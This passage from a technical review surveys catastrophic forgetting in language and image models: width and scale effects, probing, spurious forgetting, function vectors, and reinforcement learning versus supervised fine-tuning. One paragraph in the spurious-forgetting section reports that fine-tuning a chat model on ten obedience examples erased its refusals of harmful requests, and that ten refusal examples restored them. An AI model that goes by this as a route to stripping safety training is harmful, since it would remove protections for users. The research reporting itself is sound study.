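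Cossu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to sort abstracts by subject in the usual class-incremental way, with two new subjects at a time. Its final accuracy was 19.95%, which means it recognised only the last two of the ten subjects, while joint training on all ten reached about 80%. So the same model, with the same kind of text, can appear to forget almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the training and the test.

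### Why wider networks might forget less

One proposed explanation for the effect of size builds on the gradient test that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used. If two tasks' gradients are at right angles, a small step on the new task leaves the old loss unchanged. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million. Real gradients are not random, but this shows why a network with more weights has more directions in which it can learn a new task with little effect on the old one.

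*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) found that widening networks without pre-training reduced forgetting. Widening a small network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer cut its average forgetting on rotated digits from 36.9 points to 26.7. On Split CIFAR-100 with task labels, making a CNN eight times wider cut forgetting from 37.3 points to 29.4. In the wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular and had more values near zero, and the weights changed less relative to their size.

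Extra depth did not reduce forgetting. With about 3.6 million weights each, a 10-layer CNN forgot 29.4 points and a narrower 28-layer CNN forgot 36.2. This may explain why Ramasesh and colleagues saw no benefit from size in ResNets trained from scratch, since their larger ResNets had more layers but were no wider.

The benefit of width depends on how long the network trains. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that width helps CNNs trained on each task for only a few passes, but not CNNs trained until they have learned each task well. Theoretical work finds similar limits. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) finds that each further increase in width helps less, and *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) finds a benefit when training stops early and the features stay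 nearly fixed.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) explains these mixed results by how much a network's features change during training. Training is "lazy" if the features hardly change and "rich" if they change a lot. With the standard set-up, widening a network makes training lazier, and forgetting falls. With a set-up that keeps the amount of feature change constant, widening the network no longer reduced forgetting.

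They then varied the amount of feature change directly, on a scale from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). With joint training on CIFAR-10, more change always gave better results. When the classes arrived in sequence, the best value was about 0.1, and forgetting rose sharply above that. So width helps partly by making the network learn less from the new data, much as freezing does. They used small image networks, and it isn't clear how well the result applies to a pre-trained language model with billions of weights.

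### Do larger language models forget more or less?

Luo and colleagues found that larger BLOOMZ models forgot more, but Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger image networks forgot less, and Harmon and colleagues found the same for larger released language models. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how forgetting was measured. All the BLOOMZ models fell almost to chance, so the larger ones lost more because they started with higher scores.

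The ImageNet results show the same effect. After training on house numbers, ResNet-200 lost 44 points and ResNet-26 lost 38, but both lost more than 99% of their starting score. After the milder training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-200 lost less than ResNet-26, both in points and as a share of its starting score. Comparing models of different sizes therefore reveals little about the effect of size if the training wipes out nearly all of every model's earlier performance.

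The studies also treated the learning rate differently. Ramasesh and colleagues compared each network's best results across several rates, while Luo and colleagues used one rate throughout. Larger models often need a lower rate, so a single rate can put them at a disadvantage.

On TRACE, the two chat models with 13 billion weights lost far more on MMLU than their 7-billion-weight versions. Guessing cannot explain this difference, because all four models still scored well above chance. Using the same learning rate for both sizes might be the cause, but nobody has tested this.

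In other experiments, larger models forgot less. T0 with 11 billion weights forgot slightly less than T0 with 3 billion. In the formula Bethune and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning runs, the main forgetting term for scientific papers is less than a fifth as large for a model with ten times as many weights. The fine-tuning runs used little new text, and T0's training included replay of old data, while the TRACE models trained on eight narrow tasks without any old data. Size seems to help when further training is mild or includes old material, but it does not reliably protect a model from long, narrow training.

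### Pre-trained models that control robots

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pre-training have already greatly reduced forgetting. Developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage wiped out the previous ones. The essay also attributes the reduction to data that bridges the stages and penalties that keep a model close to its earlier version. It acknowledges that some forgetting remains, but describes this as a smaller weakness than language models' failure to build on earlier learning as efficiently as people do.

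The argument shows that developers can limit how much the models forget, as the low figures from Harmon and colleagues also suggest, but it doesn't show that the models would resist forgetting without that help.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) separates these two possibilities in a study of robots. It tested two models with 3 billion weights, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5. Each combines a pre-trained model for images and text with a part that outputs a robot arm's movements. The models learned ten simulated tasks in turn, such as putting a bowl on a stove, while replaying some data from earlier tasks. The table shows the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, after the model went on to later tasks, averaged over three sets of ten tasks. The small transformer in the table has about 15 million weights,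 most of them not pre-trained.

| Old data stored per task | Pi0 | GR00T | Small transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 20% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 26.2 |
| About 2% | 11.7 | 18.4 | 46.3 |
| About 0.2% | 58.3 | 74.7 | 71.0 |

Large models that replayed a fifth of the old data forgot almost nothing. Without replay, Pi0 lost 70 points on one of these sets and GR00T lost 75, and EWC made little difference. GR00T's image and language parts were frozen, so the damage must have occurred in the part that controls movement. The models also trained on old data more often than the percentages suggest, because half of the training examples came from the stored data, regardless of how much was stored.

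Pre-training helped Pi0 both learn and remember. With a fifth of the old data, a version trained from scratch also showed no forgetting, but its average success rate was 66%, compared with 86% for the fully pre-trained version. Model size also affected forgetting. Among versions trained from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points on earlier tasks and the largest gained 5.

Pi0 also relearned lost tasks quickly, returning to its earlier peak in 6–11% of the training steps it had originally needed. The small transformer needed a third of the original steps on one set of tasks and more than the original number on the other three.

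## Is the forgotten knowledge erased or only out of reach?

A language model that has stopped giving the right answers often still has much of the knowledge behind them. Brief retraining, a different prompt or a small change to the model's internal state can bring many of the answers back. But some knowledge is permanently lost, and probes can make that loss look smaller than it is. Probes are a common way of looking for hidden knowledge.

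### Retraining only the classifier

In an earlier experiment, BERT's accuracy on old text tasks could fall almost to zero, but replaying 100 old examples, which takes four training steps, was enough to restore it. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, doubted that four steps could teach BERT a task from scratch and suspected that it had never really forgotten the old ones.

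They trained BERT on five datasets in turn, including news stories and product reviews. They then froze it and trained a new linear classifier for each dataset. With these classifiers, average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order of the tasks. A model trained on all five datasets together scored 78.9%. (Each new classifier had a fairly easy job, because it learned only the classes of its own dataset.)

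BERT's features explain how it could fail on old tasks yet retain much of what it had learned from them. After BERT learned a new task, the feature vectors of old texts had rotated into the region occupied by the new texts, so the original classifier misclassified old texts as new ones. But old texts that had been close together mostly stayed close together, and the old classes stayed apart from one another, so a classifier that only has to separate the old classes can still do so.

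Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, ran a much broader test, with more than 20 methods, four kinds of text classification and models of up to 1.2 billion weights. On the 150 intents of CLINC150, split into 15 tasks, sequential fine-tuning reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 10%. The accuracy of a linear probe trained on data from all 15 tasks barely fell after the second task. For a 410-million-weight version of the language model Pythia, the probe finished at 91% and the model's own classifier at 9%.

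### How a classifier drifts away from good features

A linear classifier keeps one vector for each class. It scores each class by taking the dot product of that vector with the text's feature vector, then predicts the class with the highest score. Zheng and colleagues found that the feature vectors of different texts all point in much the same direction. Training on a new class pushes the old classes' vectors away from the new texts' features. Because the old texts' features point in almost the same direction, this also pushes the old classes' vectors away from the texts they should match.

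Suppose an old text has the features (1, 0.3) and a new text has (1, −0.3). The old class has the vector (0.5, 1), and the new class starts at (0, 0). The old text scores 0.8 for its own class and 0 for the new one, so it is classified correctly. The new text scores 0.2 for the old class and 0 for its own, so it is misclassified. Training on the new text adds its features to the new class's vector and subtracts them from the old one's. Once these updates total one full step, the new class's vector is (1, −0.3) and the old class's is (−0.5, 1.3). The new text is now classified correctly, but the old text scores −0.11 for its own class and 0.91 for the new one. The features have not changed, and the sign of the second feature still separates the two texts.

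Zheng and colleagues checked whether the new classes were winning because their vectors were longer, and found that they weren't. The old vectors had turned away from their original positions relative to the features. They used this finding to design a simple method, SEQ*:

1. Train the whole model on the first task for one to three passes, then freeze it.
2. For each new task, train only the vectors of its own classes and leave the older ones alone.
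3. Compare texts and classes by angle only, so that a new class can't win just by having a longer vector.
4. If the number of tasks is known, reserve outputs for the future classes from the start. (This step is optional.)

The table shows final class-incremental accuracy for the Pythia model with 410 million weights, with no stored examples. Banking77 contains bank customers' requests, and FewRel and TACRED contain relations between things named in a text. The second row gives the best result on each dataset from six published methods, including versions of LAMOL.

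| Training | Topics | CLINC150 | Banking77 | FewRel | TACRED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19.7 | 9.3 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Best of six published methods | 74.5 | 47.1 | 57.0 | 37.1 | 32.7 |
| Old class vectors frozen, angles only | 51.0 | 64.3 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 28.9 |
| SEQ* | 50.8 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
| SEQ* with reserved outputs | 70.6 | 84.5 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 44.3 |

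SEQ* beat the best published method on three of the five datasets, and on four when it could reserve outputs. It trained on CLINC150 in 24 minutes, while the other methods took 68 to 199 minutes.

The third row tells us the most about forgetting, because the model's body kept training on every task and only the old class vectors stayed fixed. Accuracy on CLINC150 still reached 64%, compared with 6% when the old vectors could move. The features must therefore have stayed close enough to their old positions for the old vectors to keep working, and showing this required no old data.

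SEQ* does less well when the model has to learn something new. In one dataset, the model must identify detailed types of names, such as airports and hotels, which it may not have learned in pre-training. SEQ* scored 28% on this dataset, while the best competing method scored 35%. SEQ* also does less well when classes from different tasks overlap, as "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" do in the topics dataset. Like the frozen networks in vision, SEQ* avoids forgetting mostly by learning very little after the first task.

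### Problems with probes

A probe needs labelled examples of the old tasks, so a high score doesn't mean that the model itself can use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that features can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property from a model's features well above chance even when that property was random noise irrelevant to the model's task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also warns that complex probes may pick up features the network doesn't use, which is one reason to prefer linear probes like Tao and Zheng's.

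On CLINC150, the probe scored 91.08% after Pythia had trained on all 15 tasks, but it had already scored 91.05% before Pythia trained on any of them. The high score therefore isn't evidence that Pythia remembered anything from those tasks. Even versions of Pythia with random weights gave high probe scores after training on the same sequence. The FewRel result is more convincing because the probe score rose from 52% to 77%. However, most gains like this came from a general adjustment to a new kind of task, which later tasks of the same kind would preserve.

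Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, turned this concern into a measure. Write P(t, i) for the probe's accuracy on task i after the network has trained on task t. The relative forgetting of task i is then

[P(i, i) − P(t, i)] / [P(i, i) − P(i−1, i)],

the share of what the network gained from training on the task that it has since lost. Suppose the probe scores 60% just before a task, 75% just after it and 62% at the end. The drop is only 13 points, which looks mild, but the network has lost 13 of the 15 points it gained, or 87%.

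Hess and colleagues trained image networks from random weights on 19 tasks of five classes each. By the relative measure, forgetting was about as large in the features as in the outputs, except on the first few tasks. They then trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, the probe scored nearly the same on that task with either network. This suggests that the first network could have learned nearly everything it still held about the task from the other tasks.

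Pre-trained networks may retain more of what they learned. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call forgetting "shallow" if a new classifier could repair it and "deep" if the features themselves are lost. Their pre-trained image networks showed almost no deep forgetting. But they measured the absolute drop in probe accuracy, so the objection from Hess and colleagues applies to them too. Wu and colleagues found a clear loss when they probed BERT's layers, so pre-training doesn't always protect the features.

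Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that a small store of old images protects the features, but the outputs recover fully only when the store holds nearly all the old data. Many boundaries between two classes fit a few stored images perfectly, and training on those images alone can't determine which boundary fits the rest of the old data.

This gap between features and outputs was much smaller when each task had its own outputs. A language model that writes its answers uses one output layer for every task, so it may be especially prone to shallow forgetting. That is an inference from image networks, though, and since shallow forgetting also happens in vision, it can't by itself explain why language models do worse.

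Knowledge that is only out of reach can later be erased. For a network trained until its features settle, Lanzillotta and colleagues derive that information about forgotten classes survives only in directions that the new training doesn't use. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then multiplies the average of this remaining signal by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.0001, about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps.

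### Models that write their answers

Researchers can look for hidden abilities in a language model without any further training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan restored lost abilities by changing the prompt. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the abilities must still have been there. They hypothesize that fine-tuning disturbs how the model infers which task a prompt calls for.

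In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by changing the model's internal state. A function vector represents the task a model is carrying out. To find it, they gave the model several worked examples with the answers shuffled, which normally makes it fail. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time (a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones) with its average output from correct examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that helped most.

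Researchers fine-tuned several chat models on a series of tasks, then added the original model's function vector for an older ability back at one layer. In one case, this raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the newest task's vector also helped, and in another case raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5% to 49.1%. The researchers tried adding the vector at five different layers and reported the best result, which somewhat overstates the benefit. Still, adding one vector can hardly teach a model common sense, so at least part of the ability had survived.

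Worked examples in a prompt can make a model's forgetting look worse, even though they should make the task clearer. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score without examples fell from 57.9% to 47.4%. With five examples, it fell from 59.0% to 24.2%, about the score expected from guessing among four endings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training had tied the model's use of examples to the new tasks. So failing with one prompt does not prove that the model has lost an ability, and a user may have to search for a prompt that works.

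### Old answers about invented people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" if the model still stores the knowledge. In their clearest test, they controlled exactly what the model knew by pre-training it on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as where each was born and studied. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people. This taught it no new facts, only how to use the stored ones. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

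Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then trained the damaged model for one pass on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so correct answers had to come from knowledge the model already had. After retraining, the model from step 150 got almost all of the answers right, and the model from the end of the stage got 96% right. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the model produces the whole answer itself. The retraining was short but not tiny, since it covered 50,000 people.

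By the end of the last stage, the model answered only about 11% of the old questions without help. About 85 percentage points of the drop came from knowledge it still had but couldn't use without help, and about 4 points came from knowledge it had lost. Zheng and colleagues treat performance as the sum of knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a task. Multiplying the two would fit their result better, because a model with all the knowledge but no alignment scores close to zero.

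The effects of safety training can disappear and return in the same way. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it fully obedient cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten other harmful requests, each with a refusal written by the original model, brought the score back to about 99%.

In the biography experiment, the first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage, which suggests that these steps were undoing that stage's changes. The resulting changes in the features began in the lower layers and built up from one layer to the next. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried freezing the lower layers. The table shows accuracy on the old and new people after the last stage.

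| Training on the new people | Old people | New people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| LAMOL (self-generated replay) | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Eight lowest layers frozen | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Seven lowest layers frozen, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay, 20% of old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Freezing did far better than EWC and needed no old data, but the model still failed to recall more than half of the old answers. Replay preserved many more of them. LAMOL's weak result is consistent with the earlier doubts about self-generated replay of rare facts. Fewer than a fifth of its generated examples remained after the researchers removed duplicates, badly formed text and examples that matched no real person.

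The best number of layers to freeze depends on how much the model has to learn. In the obedience experiment, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2%. On TRACE, freezing three layers of Llama-3-8B raised the final average from 47.4% to 53.2%. But when the model had to learn new facts, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only the lowest layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised the rate from 62.5% to 70.9%.

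### Forgetting that reverses itself

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain the model on people it had already learned about to recover the old answers. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where old answers return while the model trains only on new facts. They pre-trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as home town, they split the possible answers in half, using one half for group A and the other for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

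The model's recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The collapse had little effect on group B. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without the collapse and recovery.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a memory with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. Each fact has a key k, which stands for the question, and the memory's prediction is

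p = softmax(W₂ · RMS(W₁k)).

The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. The RMS step rescales h to a fixed length. The second layer gives each possible answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. All questions have something in common, such as their wording, so each key has a shared part and an individual part:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e.

Here μ is the same for every fact, e is a random direction for each one, and α sets how much the keys share.

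As in the toy model at the start, a training step on a new fact moves the hidden state of an old fact by an amount that depends on the error and on the overlap of the two keys. The individual parts of the keys barely overlap, so the overlap between any two keys is about α. The errors are also similar at first, because all the new answers lie in B's half of the vocabulary and the model has not yet learned to favour that half. Training therefore pushes all the hidden states, old and new, in one shared direction. This raises the scores of all the answers in B's half, which then score higher than the correct answers for group A. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, though, the correct answer for most facts in A still scored highest among the answers in A's half.

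The shift grows large because the memory rescales its hidden states. Suppose a state has an individual part of length 1, which is particular to its fact, and a shared shift of length s. After rescaling, the individual part makes up 1/√(1 + s²) of the state's length, which is 100% when s is 0 and only 32% when s is 3. A larger shift therefore weakens the individual part. Early in training, this reduces the loss because the individual parts of the new facts lead to confident wrong answers. Once the memory has learned the new facts, their individual parts lead to the right answers, so weakening them increases the loss. Training then shrinks the shift for both old and new facts.

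In symbols, if the individual part has length σ, the shift changes at a rate proportional to

σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

γ_sh measures how much the shared direction helps the correct new answers, and γ_ind measures how much the individual parts help them. At first γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, so the shift s grows. Later γ_sh is close to zero and γ_ind is positive, so s shrinks. Without the rescaling step, the γ_ind term disappears and nothing reduces the shift.

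The reversal takes time because the memory learns individual facts slowly. The shared error acts on every state with weight α, while a fact's own error acts on its state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared error had 64 times the weight. Meanwhile, each old state drifts slightly towards the answers of new facts whose keys resemble its own. These small drifts differ from fact to fact, and they cause the erosion as they add up.

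### Removing the shared shift

If this explanation is right, removing one factor should change the pattern, and it did in the simulated memory. When the keys shared little structure, or when the new answers came from both halves, only gradual forgetting remained. Without the rescaling step, recall collapsed and never recovered.

Palit and colleagues then intervened in the trained transformer by taking the change in answer scores for each old fact in group A since the start of fine-tuning and subtracting the average change over similar facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When they instead kept only the average change, accuracy still collapsed and recovered, though the collapse was shallower. Changes to the learning rate and batch size made the lowest point come up to three times later, but it still came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. A higher learning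 rate made the collapse deeper, so some of the harm that earlier studies blamed on high rates may be reversible.

The last test used OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model with about a billion weights, and 422 facts that it could already recall. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on invented people with random employers, cities and languages, and another on real products whose manufacturers the model couldn't name. Recall of the old facts dropped in both copies but recovered only in the first. A likely reason is that a product's type is a clue to its maker, as a car model is to a carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new answers and training never reverses it. This wouldn't happen with the invented people, because their names give no clue to their randomly assigned details.

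Most of the old facts were still in the second copy. The researchers took the total change to each weight matrix, found the single direction that accounted for most of it, and removed that direction. This restored most of the lost facts in both copies, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair lowered recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the repaired model recalled more old facts than the ordinary fine-tuned model.

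The evidence for the mechanism is strong in the small transformer, where Palit and colleagues built in the conditions the mechanism needs. The evidence is more tentative for ordinary language models, because they tested only one pre-trained model, the real products differed from the invented people in other ways, and all the experiments concerned short facts. They expect the recovery to be weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general.

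### Which losses can be undone

A loss is easiest to reverse when training has changed one thing that many old answers depend on, such as the form of a reply or the tendency to refuse. Training on ten refusals could restore safety because refusing is largely a single behavior. Retraining on half of the invented people restored answers about the other half because all the questions required the same missing skill. A few examples can't restore thousands of unrelated facts, since each has changed in a different way. Features that only one old task needed are just as hard to recover without that task's data.

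A low score can mean that knowledge has been erased or that it is only out of reach, and the near-chance MMLU results that Luo and colleagues reported could include both. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes telling them apart during training by measuring how far the features have moved, but a fact can be lost even when the features stay similar, for the same reasons that make probes unreliable. Retraining the model on some old items and testing it on others is a better check, if the developer has old items to use.

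A hidden answer is as useless to users as an erased one. They see only what the model writes, usually can't retrain the model, and may not know that it once did better. A chat model that complies with every harmful request is dangerous even if ten examples would fix it. Users also can't rely on the knowledge returning with time, since the old facts never recovered after OLMo was trained on real products, and longer training erodes more knowledge.

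The distinction matters more to the developer, who can choose a cheaper repair if the knowledge is still there. For example, *HyperRepair* (2026) keeps the fine-tuned weights frozen and adds a small correction alongside them, meant to recover general abilities without losing the new specialist ones. The developer can switch the correction off to restore the fine-tuned model exactly.

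## Do newer training methods stop language models forgetting?

Training methods from 2025 and 2026 have made language models forget much less, but none has stopped forgetting altogether. The method with the most evidence is training a model on answers it generates itself. This works well when the model can already do part of the new task, and less well when the task is very different from what it has already learned. Other methods limit which weights change or store new knowledge outside the weights, but they often make the model learn new material less well.

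### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies the answers, and training makes the model more likely to write them. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just written itself. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. In GRPO, the algorithm that most of the studies below use, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores each one, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An answer with score r then gets the weight

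A = (r − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

On-policy training tends to keep a model near its starting behaviour, because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. The KL divergence, which Marek and colleagues used as a penalty, can also show how far the behaviour has moved. Their version weights each word by its old probability. The version here weights each whole answer y by its new probability q(y), and compares that with its old one, p(y):

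Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)].

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two different right answers 30% and 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answer and scales up the right ones in proportion, the model gives them 75% and 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is log 2.5, or 0.92. If the training data instead always contains the rarer right answer, the model ends up giving that one every time, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that scaling up the right answers in proportion gives the lowest KL divergence of any solution that is always right. It also proves that an idealised form of reinforcement learning finds the closest such solution the model can represent.

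### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on one task at a time and then tested their other abilities, including maths and safety. The training tasks were following instructions (IFEval), MMLU questions, and Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. The supervised answers came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Each cell of the table gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

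| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +18.4, −3.4 | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +14.6, +0.2 | +9.4, −14.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

GRPO caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases. Models trained with it learned about seven points less on instructions than models given supervised training, but far more on Countdown. Lowering the learning rate for supervised training reduced forgetting, but the models then did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

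Some of the drops in performance after supervised training seem to come from changes in how the models reply. After supervised training on Countdown, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that had lost some knowledge would still win sometimes, so Llama had probably started to answer in an unsuitable form.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised training. They trained dozens of copies with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping general abilities, so a poor choice of learning rate can't explain their result. Reinforcement learning left scores on six general tests nearly unchanged, while supervised training improved performance on the new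 task only by lowering those scores.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. This is closer to the classic continual-learning tests. After supervised training, the model's final accuracy on each task was on average 10.4 points below its best on that task, compared with 2.3 points after GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after supervised training and rose to 48.3% after GRPO. Supervised training on all seven tasks together also lowered the score, to 33.2%, so most of the drop did not come from learning the tasks in sequence.

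GRPO also did better than replay in a shorter test with a smaller model. Supervised training lost 4.4 points, supervised training with 25% replay lost 2.8, and GRPO lost 0.4. In a text-only test, with school maths followed by medical exam questions, supervised training lost 10.4 points and GRPO lost 1.8.

However, the model learned some tasks less well with GRPO than with supervised training. On questions about medical images, its score rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO, compared with 62.2% after supervised training. Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised training, which may explain part of the forgetting it caused. Their result is therefore weaker evidence than that of Shenfeld and colleagues, who varied the settings.

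### Why fresh answers matter

GRPO differs from supervised training in several ways, and researchers disagree about which one protects the model from forgetting. Lai and colleagues attribute the protection to the weights A. If all the model's answers to a prompt are wrong, that prompt has no effect under GRPO, whereas supervised training forces the model towards an answer that may be far beyond its current ability.

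Two experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a simpler on-policy method that trains a model only on its own right answers, without negative weights. The model retained old abilities about as well as with GRPO. When they instead trained it on right and wrong answers from other models, it lost about as much as with supervised training. Chen and colleagues also found little forgetting with a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, though it usually improved performance on the new task less than GRPO did. But models trained with these simpler methods also learn nothing when every answer is wrong, so the results don't rule out that part of Lai's explanation.

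All three groups found that GRPO can protect old abilities without an added KL penalty. Lai and colleagues had to restart training several times when they removed the penalty, so the penalty seems to help mainly by keeping training stable.

The model needs to keep writing new answers as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues had models answer the training questions before any training, then fine-tuned them on their own correct answers. According to the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, these answers should be the closest possible target to the original model. Yet after this training on MMLU, a Llama model with a billion weights lost 34.6 points on other tests, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. Its KL divergence from the original model was also about ten times higher than after GRPO. Repeated training on a small, fixed set of answers probably moved the model far from the behaviour that had produced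 them. Models that wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data showed little or no forgetting. This takes less computation than writing new answers at every training step, as GRPO does.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting without using any old data. They first trained a small image network to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, they accepted any even number as an answer, so many solutions were equally good. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and tested how much it had forgotten about clothes.

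The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the new task, which accounted for 96% of the variation. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34–58%, even when the researchers weighted each change by its Fisher information, as EWC does. They also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the lowest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so supervised training is not harmful in itself.

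The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld's experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, or about 27% of the variation. In one comparison, supervised training moved a model three times as far from its starting point as training on its own initial answers, but caused slightly less forgetting. Developers can use high KL divergence as a warning sign, but a low value doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its old abilities.

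Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show when on-policy training protects old knowledge. In it, a model's possible answers lie along a line, and its probabilities form a large hump for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. Training has to move the smaller hump to the right place. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised training and reinforcement learning minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. Supervised training draws its examples from the target, so the model must spread its probability to cover them. In the simulation, this took some probability away from the old hump. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that it draws examples from the model itself, and it moved the small hump while leaving the old one mostly intact.

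In the one-hump model, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training. It also began to cause forgetting in the two-hump model when the target was further away. Reinforcement learning should therefore cause more forgetting on tasks that are very unlike what the model can already do.

### Reinforcement learning can still forget

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this with newer tasks. They point out that the image questions used by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pre-training. Their benchmark, MRCL, uses five tasks published in 2025: medical questions, navigation, maths, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights. The first two columns are averages over the five tasks, and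 the last is an average over 11 tests of other abilities.

| Training | Just after learning each task | At the end | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 34.5 | 59.5 |
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| GSPO, a newer algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

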